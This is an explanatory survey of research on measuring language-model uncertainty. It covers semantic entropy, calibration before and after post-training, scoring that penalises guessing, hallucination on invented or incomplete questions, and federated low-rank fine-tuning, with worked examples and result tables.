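A language model assigns a probability to each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer. This is a poor measure of confidence, because a model can consistently give the same fact and still spread its probability over many ways of wording it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, instead measure uncertainty over meanings. They have the model answer the same question several times, usually ten, and group two answers together if each implies the other. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups' probabilities. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a group's share of the sampled answers can replace its probability when a commercial model's token probabilities aren't available.

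Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, with "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times, "Australia's capital is Canberra" once and "Sydney" twice. Treating each wording as a different answer gives an entropy of 1.85 bits. Grouping the answers by meaning leaves eight for Canberra and two for Sydney, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.72 bits. If all ten answers named Sydney, the semantic entropy would be zero, so the method can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

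Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy separates wrong answers from right ones. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, it had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping. A classifier trained on the model's internal features scored 0.687, and it did worse when the new questions came from a different source than its training questions. Semantic entropy needs no such training, but it can be too high when the grouping is too strict, as happened when some answers gave a full date and others only the year.

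Those models are now old, but *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports similar AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.84 on five datasets. The advantage over plain entropy was large for biomedical questions (0.842 against 0.678) but negligible for mathematical word problems (0.841 against 0.835). *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) notes that the repeated answers also take 5 to 10 times as much computation. Another method needs less computation because it estimates semantic entropy from the network's internal features in a single pass.

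A developer still has to choose the entropy above which the model should decline to answer. Conformal prediction can set that threshold using held-out questions, but its guarantee covers only new questions from the same source.

### Calibration after post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer (post-training). In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions of general knowledge, before and after post-training. They measured confidence from token probabilities and by asking the model for a percentage. The table shows the larger model from each of three families, before and after post-training. Accuracy is in per cent and expected calibration error (ECE) in points.

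| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0 → 79.3 | 5.7 → 10.9 | 17.3 → 41.4 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4 → 83.2 | 4.0 → 13.7 | 40.4 → 67.6 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0 → 74.5 | 10.3 → 24.5 | 52.1 → 67.7 |

Post-training made the models more accurate but worse calibrated by both measures. The errors for stated percentages were very high partly because the researchers asked the models about each of the four options separately, so three-quarters of the options they rated were wrong. A model that said 90% every time would have an ECE of 65 points.

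Models also stated higher confidence in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. When they stated confidence as a percentage, the average difference was 18 points, though only 1.5 for the larger Llama. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence. This reduced calibration error in their tests, but anything that lowers confidence helps when most of the answers are wrong. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary use, where a good model is usually right.

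Post-training need not make a model overconfident. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes extra training on confidence targets based partly on how often the model answers each question correctly. This training reduced calibration error across 16 benchmarks with little change in accuracy.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that grading by accuracy alone rewards guessing. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

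p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points, so answering with 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. "I don't know" scores zero and is the better choice.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested the argument on four leading models of late 2025 in a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Each model answered 4,326 factual questions. They then added a simple check, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. The table gives percentages of all questions, and the percentage of wrong answers is calculated from the published scores.

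| Model | Correct, without → with check | Wrong, without → with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wants a high accuracy score has a reason not to use it. When the instructions stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the check, and would have done better by declining every question. This is strong evidence that the models were overconfident. Accuracy-based grading plausibly caused the overconfidence, but these results don't prove it.

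### Unfamiliar and incomplete questions

Researchers who can't inspect a model's training text can still ask it about things that don't exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 invented species names and allowed them to answer "NA". The models made up answers for between 0.5% and 92% of the names. GPT-5 did so for 2.5% and Grok 4 for 4%, so the best models can decline reliably when the instructions allow it. A model that always answered "NA" would get a perfect score, so the test doesn't show how well the models tell real species from invented ones.

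Models do worse when a question leaves out information and nothing in the prompt suggests declining to answer. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave five open models 142 questions, each in a complete version and a version that omitted the main subject, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined in 34% of the incomplete cases. Among the answers they gave, the error rate rose from 39% to 52%.

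Three-quarters of all wrong answers contained no expression of doubt, so the wording gave users little warning. Models hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Sadi and colleagues also found more errors on specialist questions than on general ones (57% against 34%). Over half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, so that gap may reflect trick questions as much as unfamiliar subjects. The researchers used the lowest reasoning settings available, and more reasoning might have helped.

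### Federated fine-tuning

A group of hospitals could adapt an existing language model to their notes without sharing them. Training and sending all its weights would be too much for most clients, so they usually leave the original weights W unchanged and train a small addition. This method, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA, uses

W + BA

where B and A are two narrow matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With B eight columns wide and A eight rows high, the two matrices have 65,536 weights between them, 256 times fewer. *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (2026) notes that this also suits clients with little data, for whom training every weight is statistically inefficient.

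Averaging the two matrices separately can distort what the clients have learned. Suppose B and A are single numbers, with B = 1 and A = 1 on one client and B = −1 and A = −1 on another. Each client's update, the product BA, adds 1 to the original weight, but the averages of B and A are both zero, so the shared model adds nothing. Clients that start each round from the same matrices are unlikely to differ this much, but client drift makes the error larger. An alternative is to share only one of the matrices. According to *Communication-Efficient and Accurate Approach for Aggregation in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025), this helps fit the model to each client but makes it considerably worse at general tasks.

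Some evidence suggests that federated fine-tuning benefits the clients that take part. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) tested two 7-billion-parameter models on eight language tasks, one per client. Its method had the highest average score of the federated methods compared and needed half the communication of sharing both matrices. Wang (2025) notes in *Adaptive LoRA Experts Allocation and Selection for Federated Fine-Tuning* that a single shared addition often performs poorly when clients work in very different domains. Wang's method, which groups similar clients and trains a separate addition for each group, did significantly better than earlier methods. *FedALT* (2025) warns that personal additions can raise average performance while leaving some clients worse off than if they had trained alone.

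None of these results shows an improvement for new users or domains. A good average over eight tasks is weak evidence of good performance on a ninth. A new hospital could instead use the original model, which was trained on far broader text than the clients' notes.
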